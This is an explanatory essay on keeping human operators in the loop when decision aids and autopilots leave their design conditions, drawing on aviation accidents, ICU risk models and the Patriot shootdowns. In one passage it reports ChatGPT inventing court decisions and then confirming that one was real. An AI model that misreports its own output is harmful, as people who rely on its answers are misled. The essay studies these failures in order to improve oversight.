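# Keeping human operators in the loop when decision-support automation leaves its design envelope

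## What does it mean for a decision aid to leave its design envelope?

A decision aid is a computer system that assesses a situation or recommends an action while a person keeps responsibility for the decision. Some suggest treatments to doctors, and others propose schedules to dispatchers. By the early 1980s engineers were also using them to lay out circuits, and David Woods borrowed an example of this in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). An experienced designer of integrated circuits can either do the whole layout himself or let a program do it without intervening. If the program finishes with five wires undone, the designer has to fix them. But he doesn't know why the program placed anything where it did, or why it couldn't handle the rest, so he "must rethink the entire problem from the beginning".

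The designer here is the operator, the person who works with the automation and answers for the result. A pilot, a nurse or an air traffic controller can be in the same position. The program has done most of the work, perhaps very well, but the operator is no better off than he would have been without it. The five loose wires are at least easy to see. If the program had connected every wire but introduced a fault, he would have had no sign that a repair was needed.

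### The envelope and its edge

A system's design envelope is the range of situations for which its engineers designed and tested it. A decision aid leaves the envelope when the situation falls outside that range, even if nothing has broken. The layout program presumably ran as written, on a circuit harder than the ones its designers had planned for.

Vehicle engineers have the most explicit version of this idea, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, follows the engineering association SAE International in defining it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving feature. These can include the environment, the geography, the time of day and the kind of road or traffic. A vocabulary entry also titled *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature meant only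 for slow traffic on controlled-access freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A car using that feature would leave the domain when it reached roadworks.

Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle has to operate safely within the defined conditions and detect when they no longer hold. It then has to reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk, such as a stop at the roadside.

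Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) write in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that the edge of a system's design envelope may be difficult to detect. They work through an invented aid that recommends changes to an airport's live runway schedule. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In their version, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing and the aid recommends a place for it in the sequence. If the data lie at the edge of the envelope, the aid's performance may degrade, and the controller may get a recommendation that nobody could make sense of in the time available. They consider two remedies, a warning as the system nears the edge and a safety margin around the conditions it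 is expected to encounter. They also note that how to validate an operational design domain is still an open research question.

Cost is one reason designers don't widen the envelope to cover every condition. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives the example of carmakers, who assume that their cars will run in temperatures fit for human life. Building for the extreme arctic would be prohibitively expensive and would benefit almost no buyers. An exclusion like this is a deliberate choice, and the designers who make it can document it.

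There are also more possible situations than anyone could list. Take thirty conditions, such as rain, glare, a missing sign or a faulty sensor, that are each either present or absent. They combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is over a billion. A team that tested one combination every second would need 34 years, and most real conditions vary by degree, which adds more cases. Conditions also change after testing ends. A self-driving car may rely on road markings, which the EDPS notes can go missing, be damaged or be tampered with. And no designer can write a test for a condition nobody has thought of. Some cases will therefore always remain untested, and designers usually leave them to the operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the awkward consequences of this arrangement.

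### Stages and levels of automation

What the operator has left to do depends on which parts of the work are automated. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers can automate four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In the runway scheduler example, software that collects aircraft positions and flight plans automates the gathering, and software that predicts which flights a delay will affect automates the analysis. Recommending a new landing sequence automates at least part of the choice, and sending that sequence straight to the aircraft would automate the action. The aid that Larwood and colleagues invented stops at the recommendation, which the controller can accept or replace with their own plan.

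Each stage also admits of degrees, which researchers call levels of automation. The scale that Parasuraman and his co-authors used for choosing and acting has ten:

- At level 1 the computer gives no help.
- At levels 2 and 3 it offers a full set of options, then a shortlist.
- At level 4 it suggests one option.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it acts.
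- From level 7 to level 9 it acts first, and the person hears about it afterwards, with less and less certainty of hearing at all.
- At level 10 it decides and acts with no regard to the person.

A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. The runway scheduler might do all the gathering and analysis but only suggest what to do, which puts it at level 4 for the choice. Calling a system "highly automated" therefore leaves out what the machine does at each stage, which matters most to the operator.

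The separate scale for cars instead divides up the driving task, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a level 2 feature steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and does everything else. A level 3 feature does all of the driving within its operational design domain, but it may ask the user to take over after a failure or on leaving the domain. SAE calls this response the fallback and treats it as a separate function from driving, and a system that can drive may be unable to perform it. A level 4 feature performs the fallback itself. The later edition, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), also provides for a level 3 user who fails to respond, in which case the car can take a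 cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation often concern whether there is a "human in the loop". The word "loop" probably comes from control theory, where a controller senses the state of a process, acts on it, and senses the result. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. Its inventor, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, described cases in which a computer could direct the planes without the human controller.

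With a decision aid, a person in the loop takes part in each decision. A person on the loop watches the system decide and can intervene. A person out of the loop is responsible in name but can't intervene well, because they have lost track of the situation or lack the means to change it.

Merat and colleagues, a group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, wanted a measurable definition of being in the loop. They based it on whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring means understanding how the situation will develop, not just looking at the road. The group treats these states as a continuum because a driver can be more or less engaged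 from one moment to the next.

An office worker who approves every recommendation without examining it resembles the driver who steers without monitoring, and takes part in each decision only on paper. The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The EDPS calls operators in this position "formally involved but functionally unable to monitor" the system.

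A level of automation describes the role that a design gives to a person, who may not be filling it. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". That is a reasonable way to assign duties, but it doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road.

### The person as data gatherer and filter

Woods thought that designers of decision aids were giving people a peculiar role, often without meaning to. He drew a diagram of this role with a "machine expert" at the top, the environment at the bottom, and the person in between, labeled as data gatherer and solution filter.

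The user starts a session with such an aid, and the machine determines which data the user must supply. The machine then offers a solution, with a justification if the user asks for one and the software can produce it. The user accepts the solution or overrides it. Woods described this computer consultant as hypothetical and left readers to judge how many real products resembled it, though he added that people had built expert systems (programs that encode specialists' knowledge) on this plan. Their designers had concentrated on the machine's answers and typically left the user to collect the data and carry out the decision, rather than automating those jobs. In Woods's account, the user had become an interface between the machine and its environment.

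Designers in this tradition counted an aid as good if its answers were usually correct, so a person had to filter out the wrong ones. Woods wanted to judge the person and the machine together, as one joint cognitive system, and the filter looks weak by that standard. The person is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its answers. If a mistaken override would have serious enough consequences, the user may never override, whatever the circumstances. Or the user may find grounds for calling the machine unreliable and reject everything. Woods called this a double bind between responsibility and authority. He pointed out that people usually avoid it when they refer a problem to a human specialist, because they hand over both responsibility and authority.

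The operator also needs a way to do the filtering. The operator could solve the problem independently and compare answers, but then the aid has saved no work. Rougher methods are to notice that the output looks odd for this type of problem, or to remember that the machine tends to go wrong in similar situations. Woods wrote in 1985 that very little was known about how well people do this. He suggested measuring it with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting one.

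Suppose the aid is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The operator corrects a share *h* of its wrong answers, but also replaces a share *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. Together they get (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *ph* of the cases right, while the aid alone gets 1 − *p* right. The operator therefore improves the result only if *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose that inside its envelope the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the operator corrects half of its errors but spoils one in thirty of its correct answers. Together they are right about 94.3 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 95 per cent the aid would achieve alone. If the aid is wrong half of the time outside the envelope and the operator performs exactly as before, the pair is right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the aid alone.

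The figures are invented and treat all errors as equally serious, which real errors are not. But they illustrate how the same operator can slightly worsen results inside the envelope and be badly needed outside it, often with no way to tell which side a case is on. Nearly all of the operator's experience comes from inside the envelope, where leaving the aid alone works best, so it is unclear whether they can do the filtering when it matters.

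## How do decision aids fail outside their design conditions?

Some aids get gradually worse as a situation departs from what their designers planned for. Others work well up to the edge of the design envelope and then fail abruptly, often without warning. Engineers call this brittleness. Larwood and colleagues mention an extreme example, a type of program that learns by filling in a table with the situations it meets in training. If a new situation has no entry in the table, the program has no information on which to base its output.

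Most decision aids still produce an answer in situations they were not designed for. If the answer is wrong, the cause and the operator's chance of noticing both depend on how the aid works.

### A forecast treated as fact

Suppose a dispatcher asks a program for the best route to an airport two hours away. A line of storms is forecast to stay north of the direct route, so the program recommends flying direct. It has compared every permitted route, and its arithmetic is correct. But it calculates as if the forecast were certain, and forecasts are sometimes wrong.

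Suppose a detour to the south would add 20 minutes, and there is a 30 per cent chance that storms will drift across the direct route, forcing the crew to go around them late in the flight and lose 90 minutes. The direct route then adds an average delay of 0.3 × 90 = 27 minutes, so the detour is better by seven minutes on average, even ignoring the danger of flying near storms. A program that cannot represent the 30 per cent chance will recommend the direct route every time. That will turn out well on most days, but when it doesn't, the dispatcher will have seen the same firm line on the map and an equally precise arrival time.

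*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, a study of 30 airline pilots, traces the brittleness of decision aids to incomplete models of the world. Tasks like flight planning are so complex that designers often leave gaps in a tool's model, and the tool can then fail in situations they didn't anticipate. For example, a dispatcher might know that forecasts for a certain kind of storm are poor, or hear from a pilot that the storms have already moved, but the program can't use either piece of information unless it was designed to.

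The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about "literal-minded" machines in 1950. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, describes them as systems that can't detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Their actions suit the model, even when the model is wrong. If a route planner has the wrong weather forecast, improving its search would only make it find the best route for that forecast more quickly. Designers could give the program a range of possible forecasts, but it still wouldn't account for a closed runway that nobody had entered.

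### When the cases change

Many newer aids learn from past cases instead of following written rules, so their design envelope depends heavily on their training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that data and the cases the model is used on. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional machine learning has assumed that the distribution never changes, and its algorithms break down when it does, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

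Take a model that uses readings such as blood pressure and temperature to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. Several things can change after training:

- **The inputs.** The hospital might start admitting much older patients. Any given set of readings still carries the same risk, but the model has learned from few patients like these and may estimate their risk badly. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
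- **The frequency of outcomes.** The hospital might take on more severe cases, so that a larger share of patients die. In the pure form of this change, known as label shift, the patients who die have the same range of readings as those who died before, and the same goes for the survivors.
- **The relation between inputs and outcomes.** A new treatment might make a deadly infection survivable, so that the same readings now mean a lower risk. This is concept shift.

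Real changes often combine these kinds of shift. But label shift alone can make a risk score misleading, even when the score still separates patients as well as before.

Suppose a score sorts 1,000 patients at the hospital that supplied its training data into a high-risk and a low-risk group. Of the 100 patients who die, the score puts 80 in the high-risk group, along with 90 of the 900 survivors. The risk of death is therefore 47 per cent (80 in 170) in the high-risk group and 2.4 per cent (20 in 830) in the low-risk group. If the aid displays those percentages, it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match how often patients die.

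A second hospital adopts the aid. Its patients are sicker, and 300 of the 1,000 die. The score still puts 80 per cent of the patients who die, and 10 per cent of those who survive, in the high group.

| Group | Risk on display | Deaths at the first hospital | Deaths at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 47% | 80 of 170 (47%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |
| Low | 2.4% | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 60 of 690 (8.7%) |

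A doctor at the second hospital who relaxes monitoring for patients with a predicted risk below 5 per cent would do so for all 690 patients in the low group, whose real risk is almost 9 per cent.

Anyone who knows the new death rate can easily correct this. The odds of death across the whole hospital have risen from 100:900 to 300:700, a factor of about 3.9, and multiplying each group's odds by the same factor gives the correct risks. But staff have to collect outcomes to find out that the rate has changed, and the correction fails if the relation between readings and risk has changed too.

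### Hospital models and critical signs

Ordinary testing can easily miss distribution shift, because developers usually train and test a model on portions of the same data set. In a 2025 Virginia Tech study, *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues built new test cases to see how models that predict death in hospital would respond to patients in a critical state.

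The team trained models on about 21,000 intensive care records, each covering 48 hours. About 13 per cent of the patients had died. To create test cases, the researchers mostly took the records of five survivors with healthy readings and replaced some readings with dangerous ones, staying within the extremes found in the original data. This gave them 177,507 cases. In about 127,000 they changed several vital signs together, in 42,500 they changed two, and in about 7,000 only one. Another 970 cases varied the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The last 12 came from an algorithm that started with a healthy patient and changed the readings step by step, in whatever direction most increased a model's error.

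Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases. For the rest, the team used published ranges for vital signs and labeled patients whose readings stayed critical as deaths. A model passed if its estimated risk was high enough to trigger an alert.

The main comparison was among three models. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An LSTM is a neural network that processes the readings in order, and a channel-wise LSTM processes each vital sign separately before combining them. The figures below are the share of critical cases each model identified.

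| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

As a reading rises, logistic regression can only move its risk estimate in one direction, but both high and low extremes of blood pressure or temperature are dangerous. When the team raised six vital signs to critical levels together, the model's estimated risk fell below that of the original healthy patient in every case. The neural networks don't have this restriction, but they also made strange errors. The channel-wise LSTM estimated a risk near zero for 15 cases of severe brain injury.

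Pias and colleagues also tested a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and several models that combine many decision trees. The transformer responded to more of the danger signs than the LSTM did, but it missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures. One of the tree models, a random forest, did well on most vital signs but not on very fast breathing. Giving the rare deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial examples of them, helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

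The researchers attribute this to training data that clustered around normal values, which left the models little to learn from at the extremes. They measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one set of data would have to move to match another. The distance from the training data was 12.4 for an ordinary test set and 33.4 for the cases with several abnormal signs. A breast cancer model did much better on its most severe test cases, identifying at least 89 per cent of them, and the distance for those cases was only 9.8. That fits the explanation, but the two data sets cover such different things that the comparison is only suggestive.

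The study's best-known figure is that the models missed 66 per cent of the test cases. It appears in the abstract, but the paper doesn't show how the team calculated it. The university's news release, Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, restated this as a claim that 66 per cent of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed. The study can't support that claim because its patients were artificial, and most were variations on the same five people. A real patient whose blood pressure stays at a critical level for two days would rarely have perfect readings on everything else.

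Some of the labels are also debatable. Very high blood sugar is dangerous, but many patients survive it with treatment, so a model that predicts death may be right to give it a modest risk. A model whose risk estimate falls when six vital signs become critical is harder to defend. The 66 per cent figure is best read as a sign that these models respond poorly to extremes, not as the rate at which hospitals would miss patients.

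### Compensation that hides the problem

An autopilot acts instead of advising, so it can mask a problem from the crew. It keeps an aircraft steady by countering whatever pushes it off course, including the effects of ice building up on a wing or an engine losing thrust.

The crew mostly notices a disturbance through the aircraft's motion, which shows only the part the autopilot hasn't corrected. While the autopilot keeps up, that part stays near zero, however large the disturbance has become. Once the correction reaches its maximum, any further increase in the disturbance starts to show. If the autopilot then disconnects, the pilots have to deal with the whole disturbance at once.

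In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe decompensation, a pattern in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount. Doctors use the same word when a failing heart can no longer compensate for the strain on it.

On January 9, 1997, Comair Flight 3272 was descending through cloud toward Detroit with 29 people aboard. A thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the aircraft, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998). The pilots probably hadn't noticed any significant ice. They had accepted an instruction to slow to 150 knots, which left them little margin with the wing flaps retracted.

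The autopilot was flying a left turn when the aircraft began to roll further left than the turn required, so the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right. A pilot watching closely could have seen the wheel turning right while the aircraft banked left. But until about eight seconds before the crew lost control, the wheel had moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank was only slightly steeper than normal. The pilots were busy adding power to hold their speed.

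Then the autopilot disconnected by itself. Without its correction, the control surfaces on the wings moved rapidly to the left, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down before the pilots had their hands on the controls. They responded within a second but couldn't recover, and everyone aboard died.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had apparently worked normally and disconnected as designed. The stall warning did not help either, because its designers had not allowed for ice. It was set to shake the control column when the wing met the air at an angle of 10 degrees, well short of the 18 degrees at which a clean wing would stall. But wind tunnel tests showed that a wing of this shape with rough ice on it could stall at 5 or 6 degrees. Another manufacturer, ATR, had already set the warning on its own aircraft to come earlier whenever the anti-icing system was on.

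The NTSB thought the Comair pilots would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel and acted in time if they had been flying by hand. In a later incident, the crew of Westair Flight 7233, flying the same type of aircraft, felt it shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. They strayed 600 feet below their assigned altitude but regained control. They said they had turned on the wing de-icing, which the Comair crew had not done, so the autopilot may not fully explain the difference in outcome. The official probable cause of the Comair accident was the Federal Aviation Administration's inadequate regulation of flight in icing conditions.

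In an earlier accident, the correction built up over a longer period. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes a flight that lost thrust in its outer right engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel left. In a little over a minute, the wheel went from 7 degrees to 22.9 degrees, the autopilot's limit, while the aircraft stayed within a few degrees of level. Then the aircraft began rolling to the right.

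The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had banked more than 60 degrees, and it fell over 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries. The NTSB wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", but put more weight on the captain's failure to monitor his instruments, which had shown the bank for most of a minute.

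The disturbance can also come from other automation. Woods reports on a 2025 study in which Rayo and colleagues re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that when one automated system compensates for another's misbehavior, it can put the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from.

### Fluent errors and a wider envelope

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. This process produces well-known facts and, when the model has little relevant information, plausible inventions. The grammar and tone can be equally good in both.

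In 2023 a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. ChatGPT supplied court decisions that supported his argument, with names, citations and quotations, but several of them didn't exist. When he asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT said yes. He and a colleague relied on the decisions in court, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. A legal database would have returned no results for the invented cases, which would have alerted him to the problem.

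Language models have improved greatly since then, and many can now look up sources before answering. The leading models of 2026 still guess at some answers, some much more often than others.

Language models can also handle many situations that a specialized program can't. The route planner couldn't take in a pilot's remark that the storms had moved, but a language model can read and use it. The hospital models had to learn from patient records alone that a very low coma score is dangerous, while a language model's training text normally includes plenty of medical writing that explains this. Pias and colleagues suggest that language models could probably recognize such obvious dangers and screen patients before a specialized model assesses them. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, and their results for much smaller models are not evidence against it.

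But a wider envelope is harder to define. An engineer can describe the conditions for a highway driving feature in a paragraph, but nobody can do this for a model that people use for law, medicine and programming. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that existing mathematical verification methods could not scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models. People may also trust a more capable system with more important work. Woods argues that the consequences grow when such a system misbehaves, so a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

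An operator who only looks for odd answers will catch few of these failures, because a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. The storm route is as neat as any other, and the invented court decision has a proper citation. The Comair autopilot did give a visible sign, but only for a few seconds. To catch such errors, the operator usually needs information from outside the aid's answer, such as a fresh weather report, a look at the patient or the feel of the controls.

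## Why are the leftover cases given to people?

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation. The simplest method is to automate every task the technology allows and give people whatever remains. Robert Bailey named this method "leftover allocation" in 1982. In *機能配分* ("Function Allocation"), Inagaki (2018) compares the operator's share to the food left over after the machine has eaten all the tasty parts.

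Inagaki describes two other traditional methods. Designers can choose the split that costs least to develop and run, or they can compare people and machines task by task and give each task to the better performer. The best-known comparison is the Fitts list, which has 11 entries and comes from a 1951 report on the future of air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
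|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
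| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Machines have since caught up on much of the left-hand column. Computers store far more than anyone can remember, and a model that learns from examples is reasoning inductively. Designers still cite mainly improvisation and judgment as reasons to keep a person involved.

All three methods tend to give rare and unusual cases to people. Suppose one kind of case comes up twice a year and takes a person an hour each time, at a cost of $60. If automating it costs $20,000, the savings would take 167 years to cover that, so a designer who minimizes cost will leave it to the operator. A designer who follows the Fitts list will do the same, because an unusual case calls for improvisation. Under leftover allocation, the case goes to the operator because nobody has automated it.

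The $60 doesn't include the cost of keeping someone ready for a case they see twice a year. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that an operator could stay ready for a case they see so rarely.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Her argument has four premises:

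1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The rest is an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the most difficult ones.
3. Doing these tasks well takes practiced skill and current knowledge of the process.
4. Automation removes the practice and involvement that give operators this skill and knowledge.

Bainbridge concluded that the operator gets a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already running the process.

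Designers seem to work as Bainbridge described. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that most engineers want to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers see the person as a disturbance to design out. But Bainbridge noted that people keep some tasks because automating them would cost more than the product justifies, or because the public won't accept a dangerous system with no person in it. With machine learning, designers can now train a model on examples without writing down how to do the task, so the leftovers are increasingly the cases with few examples.

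Nobody chose the leftover tasks to suit a person, but they aren't all hard. Cummings mentions a traffic officer's hand signals, which most drivers follow easily but which were extremely difficult for the driverless cars of 2014. An easy task can become hard, though, when the operator hasn't done the work leading up to it. An operator who had been running a plant all morning might already know that one valve was slow to close, while someone who had only been watching the automation would have to discover this during an emergency.

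Some evidence supports the need for skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators brought a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments. When inexperienced operators tried, the output swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may become inexperienced again, and would then have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

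Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have to take over after a sudden failure don't have that time.

But the need for current knowledge depends on how quickly the operator has to act. Bainbridge thought a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so cheaply and safely. She also wanted an automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, since nobody could react in time. Her premise matters most between these extremes, as when an aircraft can't stop but its crew has a few minutes to act. An official who receives a disputed benefit claim from a computer may have days to read the file, so they need expertise but not a feel for what was happening a moment ago.

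*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel that gave some early support to the idea that automation takes away useful involvement. People detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. Later researchers measured the loss of skill itself.

Other early results were mixed. In a study by Ephrath and Young that Bainbridge discusses, people controlled a single thing better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy simulated cockpit. In another study, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning in more depth when the autopilot was on. Automation may therefore reduce practice at flying while leaving more time to think.

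Operators can also practice by taking manual control for part of each shift or by using a simulator. But instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She suggested that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

### Twenty cases a year

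Suppose an aid settles 98 per cent of 1,000 cases a year and passes the other 20 to an operator. This assumes that it can recognize those 20, which many aids can't. If such cases come in ten equally common kinds, the operator sees each kind twice a year on average. But any given kind has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of not coming up at all that year, so in an average year the operator doesn't see about one of the ten.

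An operator without the aid would have faced the same 20 difficult cases, along with the 980 that the aid now handles. Losing those 980 does more damage the more they have in common with the other 20. If a difficult case is a routine case with one odd feature, the routine work was good practice and showed the operator what normal looks like. The damage is smaller if the difficult cases are completely different, because the operator would have learned little from routine work that helps with them.

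Improving the aid gives the operator less practice. At 99.8 per cent, the operator gets two cases a year and sees each kind once every five years. An organization can offset this by pooling the work. With the original 98 per cent aid, one specialist who handles the leftovers from ten such sites would get 200 cases a year, or 20 of each kind. This could work for medical scans, which a hospital can send anywhere, but not for a power plant fault that needs someone on site within minutes.

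### Responsibility with only a veto

When an aid answers every case, the operator is in a double bind, with responsibility but little real authority. Woods noted that researchers had already observed this with simpler decision aids and in a 1976 study of an automated steel mill.

Arithmetic shows why it pushes operators toward accepting or rejecting everything. Suppose an operator suffers a loss *C*, perhaps in blame, for overriding a correct answer and a loss *D* for following a wrong one. If the operator thinks the aid is wrong with probability *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*C* from overriding and *qD* from following. Overriding is better only if *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*).

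If overriding a correct answer and following a wrong one do equal harm, the operator should override whenever the aid is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override does nine times as much harm, the operator has to be 90 per cent sure the aid is wrong before overriding. Someone who sees little besides the aid's answer will rarely be that sure, so they will accept almost everything. If following a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough to justify overriding, and they may reject many correct answers. More training could help the operator judge how likely the aid is to be wrong, but only a change in the consequences would move the threshold.

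Designers often saw a user's reluctance to accept a program's answers as a problem with the user. Woods quotes a proposal to let doctors enter the facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. The doctors might have felt more involved, but they would have had no more influence over the answer.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot system had to make this kind of decision under fire. Patriot launches missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

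John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but that changed after they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

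On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how little information the crew had. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic check that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second version of this check. Much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.

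The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and neither source explains how it got its figure. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and if the warning had been right, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

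Commanders then ordered the launchers into standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the Patriot missile's own seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Nathan White.

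*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation attributed White's death to operators at Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley's 2007 report traces the problem to the design. The Army expected operators to "take care of" whatever the system couldn't handle, but designers and testers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed operators would compensate and never tested the assumption.

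Telling aircraft from missiles would have been hard even for a well-trained crew. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false attacks among 13 apparent ones, with little on the screen to tell them apart.

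The automation also did what the Army had wanted it to do. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths. The board thought a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks but had been poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

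Automation was only part of the problem. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the aircraft's route and its faulty transponder. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft "atrophy". This fits Bainbridge's concern about lost practice, although the Army's choice of training was at least partly responsible.

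The Army later added more oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Does automation replace work or change it?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the idea of dividing up a fixed set of tasks. Their title makes fun of lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that automating part of a person's work also changes the rest, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

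The F/A-18 incident illustrates this point. Automatic mode took over firing but gave officers a new task, keeping track of which mode each battery was in. In automatic mode, an order to prepare became an order to fire. A designer who listed the tasks the crew had before automation and divided them between people and machines would have missed this.

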